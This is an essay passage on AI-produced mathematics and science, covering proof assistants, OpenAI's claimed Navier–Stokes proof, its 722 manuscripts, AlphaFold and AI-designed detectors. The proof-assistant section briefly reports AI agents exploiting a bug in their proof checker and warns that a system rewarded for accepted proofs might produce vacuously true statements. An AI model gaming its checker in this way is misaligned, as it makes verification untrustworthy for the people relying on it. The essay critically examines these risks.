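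William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, explained the unease differently. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the computer hadn't helped them do so. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

Later work supports Thurston's distinction. In the 1990s, another group found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to verify a complete version. Mathematicians became much more certain of the theorem, but fifty years after Appel and Haken, nobody has found a proof short enough to read.

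### What a proof assistant certifies

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small part of the program called the kernel does all the checking, so a mathematician has to trust only the kernel. But this trust can be misplaced, as when AI agents exploited a bug in their proof checker.

A formal statement can easily differ from what its writer intended. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, which has no negative numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0. The equation (n − 5) + 5 = n, which is true for ordinary subtraction, therefore fails when n is 3, because the left side equals 5.

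A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A machine rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts might learn to produce statements with a hidden flaw of this kind. But the statement and the definitions it uses are usually far shorter than the proof, so a person can read them.

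A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

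Lean had certified the theorem, but the argument on paper was wrong. In another example, the argument on paper was correct, and the model replaced it with a different correct one.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. They prove that this is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. But their theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from matching a particular paper with its Lean version.

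### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest test of these distinctions so far began on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity, such as speed, becomes infinite.

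*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth external force drives the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, so the proof counts as an answer. It is still unknown whether a singularity can form without an external force.

According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a second model translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours. Most mathematicians accepted the theorem because the Lean code compiled, but two weeks after the announcement they had learned little from the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained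 that it didn't separate the important parts from the routine ones.

Haste was part of the trouble. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI tools on related problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that they described a first draft of their own as "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". In September it was difficult to tell whether a proof was hard to read because its ideas were strange or because nobody had taken the time to explain them.

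On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the paper and the Lean code didn't match. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest results in the Lean code need m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by substantively different arguments. After the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the first mismatch in under four minutes.

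These differences may be harmless. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order, and needing one more derivative may not affect the final theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, the senior member of the group, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. But anyone studying the paper to learn why the theorem is true is studying an argument that Lean hasn't certified.

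By November, two mathematicians at Fudan University had worked through that argument. Lei and Ren (2026) completed their two-part account of it in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. They claim no original mathematics and aim only to make the proof readable.

In their account, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force stirs it within a bounded region. Its greatest speed then grows at least in proportion to

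(1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

as the time t approaches 1, where δ is a positive number below 1/200. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, this minimum rises by slightly more than a factor of 10. The total energy stays finite, because the fastest motion occupies an ever smaller space.

The construction begins with a swirl that shrinks and speeds up. The swirl alone doesn't satisfy the equations, because something has to transfer extra momentum in a ring-shaped region around its axis, and the amount needed grows without limit. An external force could supply it but would also become infinite, and the problem requires a smooth force.

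So the proof adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow. The average of cos x over a full wave is 0, but the average of cos² x is ½. Similarly, a pulse's velocity averages to roughly zero, but the momentum it carries does not, because that momentum depends on products of velocities. The proof uses pulses that carry the missing momentum. They leave smaller errors, so it corrects those too and repeats the process. In the end, what remains is smooth enough to count as the external force.

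This concept is not alien to mathematicians, who, as Lei and Ren point out, had already used fine oscillations to produce a chosen average effect in other fluid equations. The new part was a way to make the pulses obey the swirl's own dynamics, which first amplify and then damp them. Lei and Ren understood the argument well enough to change it. For example, they rebuild the pressure once in each round of corrections and leave out intermediate steps that OpenAI's paper included.

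Their work also gives people some reason, independent of Lean, to trust the argument on paper. But the readable proof is still long, and its second part alone runs to more than 100 pages.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

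Some of the claims would be landmarks if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a limit on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which would be a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Lance Fortnow (2026), a co-inventor of the sum-check protocol, lists the results closest to his field. He counts 40 groups in theoretical computer science alone and marks those that have a Lean proof.

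About 42% of the main results had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. For the rest, readers had only the manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors.

The first errors emerged within a day. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a report that experts had detected the error. An oracle that builds new answers on its earlier ones can spread a single mistake through many of them.

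Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how often the model produced a convincing proof of something false.

A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that anyone is interested in it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

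The texts varied in readability. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Infobae also mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. People at OpenAI had edited the paper on the zeta function to make it easier to read, but they could hardly do that for all 722. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming.

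Mathematicians' time to read proofs is becoming scarcer than the proofs themselves. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI described publication as only a first step in human understanding. The group did not endorse the results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that it asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that mathematicians can't use.

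OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. They include a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves can concentrate, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI's models translated each result into Lean the day after finding it, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. Three computer scientists will still lead a review of the disproof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, proposed the hypothesis, so they are well placed to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

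The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but it has shown the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else has only the company's word for the result.

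### Whether people already had the answer

Machines sometimes give correct answers that people had already found. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. It had been useful for searching the literature, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

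Seven months later, a newer model did disprove one of Erdős's conjectures. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the disproof has already led to further work in mathematics and computer science. If so, some people must have understood it well enough to use its ideas elsewhere.

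The Navier–Stokes result lies in between. Nobody had published a solution, but people were close to one. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it has admitted, and the company denies using their prompts or proofs. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this dispute, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. For similar reasons, Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat OpenAI's claims about single agents solving problems from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

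Biologists had a similar argument in September 2026, after Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Researchers in Copenhagen said they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. An experiment can show whether the enzymes work as described, but determining how much Claude contributed would require knowing what the researchers told it and what its training data contained.

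If a machine mostly completes ideas that people have given it, its record is weak evidence of how well it could serve as an oracle on questions about which people have no ideas.

### Accurate predictions with little theory

The best-known machine answers in science are AlphaFold's predictions of proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences. Measuring one such shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

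Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, ask entrants to predict the shapes, and compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom, far more accurately than any other entrant. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AlphaFold's developers have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories have measured only a small fraction of these, so for the rest biologists rely on AlphaFold's record with similar proteins and on the confidence score it gives each part of a structure.

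AlphaFold doesn't provide a theory of folding that a biologist could apply without it. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) counts this kind of opacity among the main shortcomings of AI in science. Someone who wants to know where a drug might attach to a protein may need only the protein's shape. The lack of a theory matters more in unusual cases. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins with small changes known to disrupt their structure, and it still predicted roughly the normal shape. The program had learned what shapes proteins usually have but apparently not everything that makes them fold that way.

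A machine can also make discoveries that people understand completely. King's team built Adam, a robot that studied which yeast genes produce which enzymes. Adam stored its knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and revised the probability of each. Anyone with the training could read why it favoured a hypothesis, and the team confirmed its conclusions by hand. But Adam could form hypotheses only in the terms its designers had given it. AlphaFold had no such restriction and solved a much harder problem.

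People can check a machine's forecast without understanding how the machine made it, by waiting to see whether it comes true. Weather is the easiest case because a forecast for next week can be checked next week. Google DeepMind's program GraphCast learned to forecast from past weather. In 2023, researchers at the company reported that it was more accurate than the leading conventional system, which uses equations of physics, on about 90% of the measures they compared.

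Forecasts of rarer events take longer to test. Suppose an oracle gives a 90% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If such events really happen 80% of the time, there is less than a 1% chance that 90 or more of them will occur, so 100 forecasts would usually expose the error. But if each forecast is about one country's annual harvest, the test takes a century.

### Detectors that physicists had to decipher

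A gravitational-wave detector sends laser light along tunnels several kilometres long and measures tiny changes in their length when a distant event, such as a collision of black holes, disturbs space. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used a program to design better detectors. The program started with large networks of simulated lasers and mirrors, then repeatedly adjusted their properties to make the simulated detector more sensitive.

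Some of the resulting designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of space covered by the best next-generation human design. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could observe up to about 3.7 times as far. Anyone can check this by simulating the designs in another program that uses the same physics. Nobody has built any of these designs, so the check depends on the simulation's accuracy.

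The physicists found the designs baffling at first. Rana Adhikari recalled in an interview that it took months to understand one of them. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. His group eventually connected the ring with a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in a detector.

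The group could explain some of the other designs, and it published 50 so that more physicists could study them. At least in this case, what looked alien was an unfamiliar use of concepts people already had, as with AlphaZero's chess ideas. This may be partly because the program could build only with components that people had chosen and that physicists have studied for a century.

### An oracle that is always right

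Three years earlier, Mario Krenn and a group of chemists, physicists and computer scientists had imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*). It would transform science and technology, but they thought it would not entirely satisfy scientists, who would want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

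One test from the philosophy of science is that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory that lets them recognise its typical consequences without doing an exact calculation. Someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. Someone with only an oracle would have to ask separately about the can, a tyre and a diver's air tank.

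If the oracle were always right and always available, it would be hard to say how this would harm her in practice. She could ask about each new case and get better answers than her own. She would need understanding mainly to think of good questions, and even this advantage may not last. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the questions it answered in October. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because the questions were so specialised or ran against what experts believed.

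Some people want understanding for its own sake. Maynard told NPR that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem had never been only to answer it. But a patient who needs a medicine can reasonably settle for one that works.

Real oracles make mistakes, and a person who knows why an answer should be true has a chance of noticing when it is false. The thought experiment leaves out this practical use of understanding. People can more safely do without understanding when something else catches the mistakes. The proof checker Lean can catch errors in a proof, as long as somebody has read the theorem's statement, and a clinical trial can catch mistaken claims about a drug. Nothing can do the same for a machine's claims about what would have happened if history had gone differently.

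One reply is that scientists have always depended on instruments they didn't understand. Daniel Fahrenheit was making mercury thermometers by 1714, more than a century before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. People trusted the thermometers because they agreed with one another and gave the same reading every time in melting ice. On this view, an oracle that has passed enough tests is another such instrument, and it would be odd to require an explanation for its answers when nobody required one for a thermometer's readings.

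The reply is a good one within the range where people have tested an instrument. In the winter of 1734–35, the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120 °F in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. It can't have been nearly that cold. Mercury freezes at about −38 °F and shrinks as it does, which had pulled the reading down. Gmelin had no reason to suspect this, because nobody knew that mercury could freeze. Scientists learned the cause about 25 years later, when Joseph Adam Braun froze some mercury in St Petersburg.
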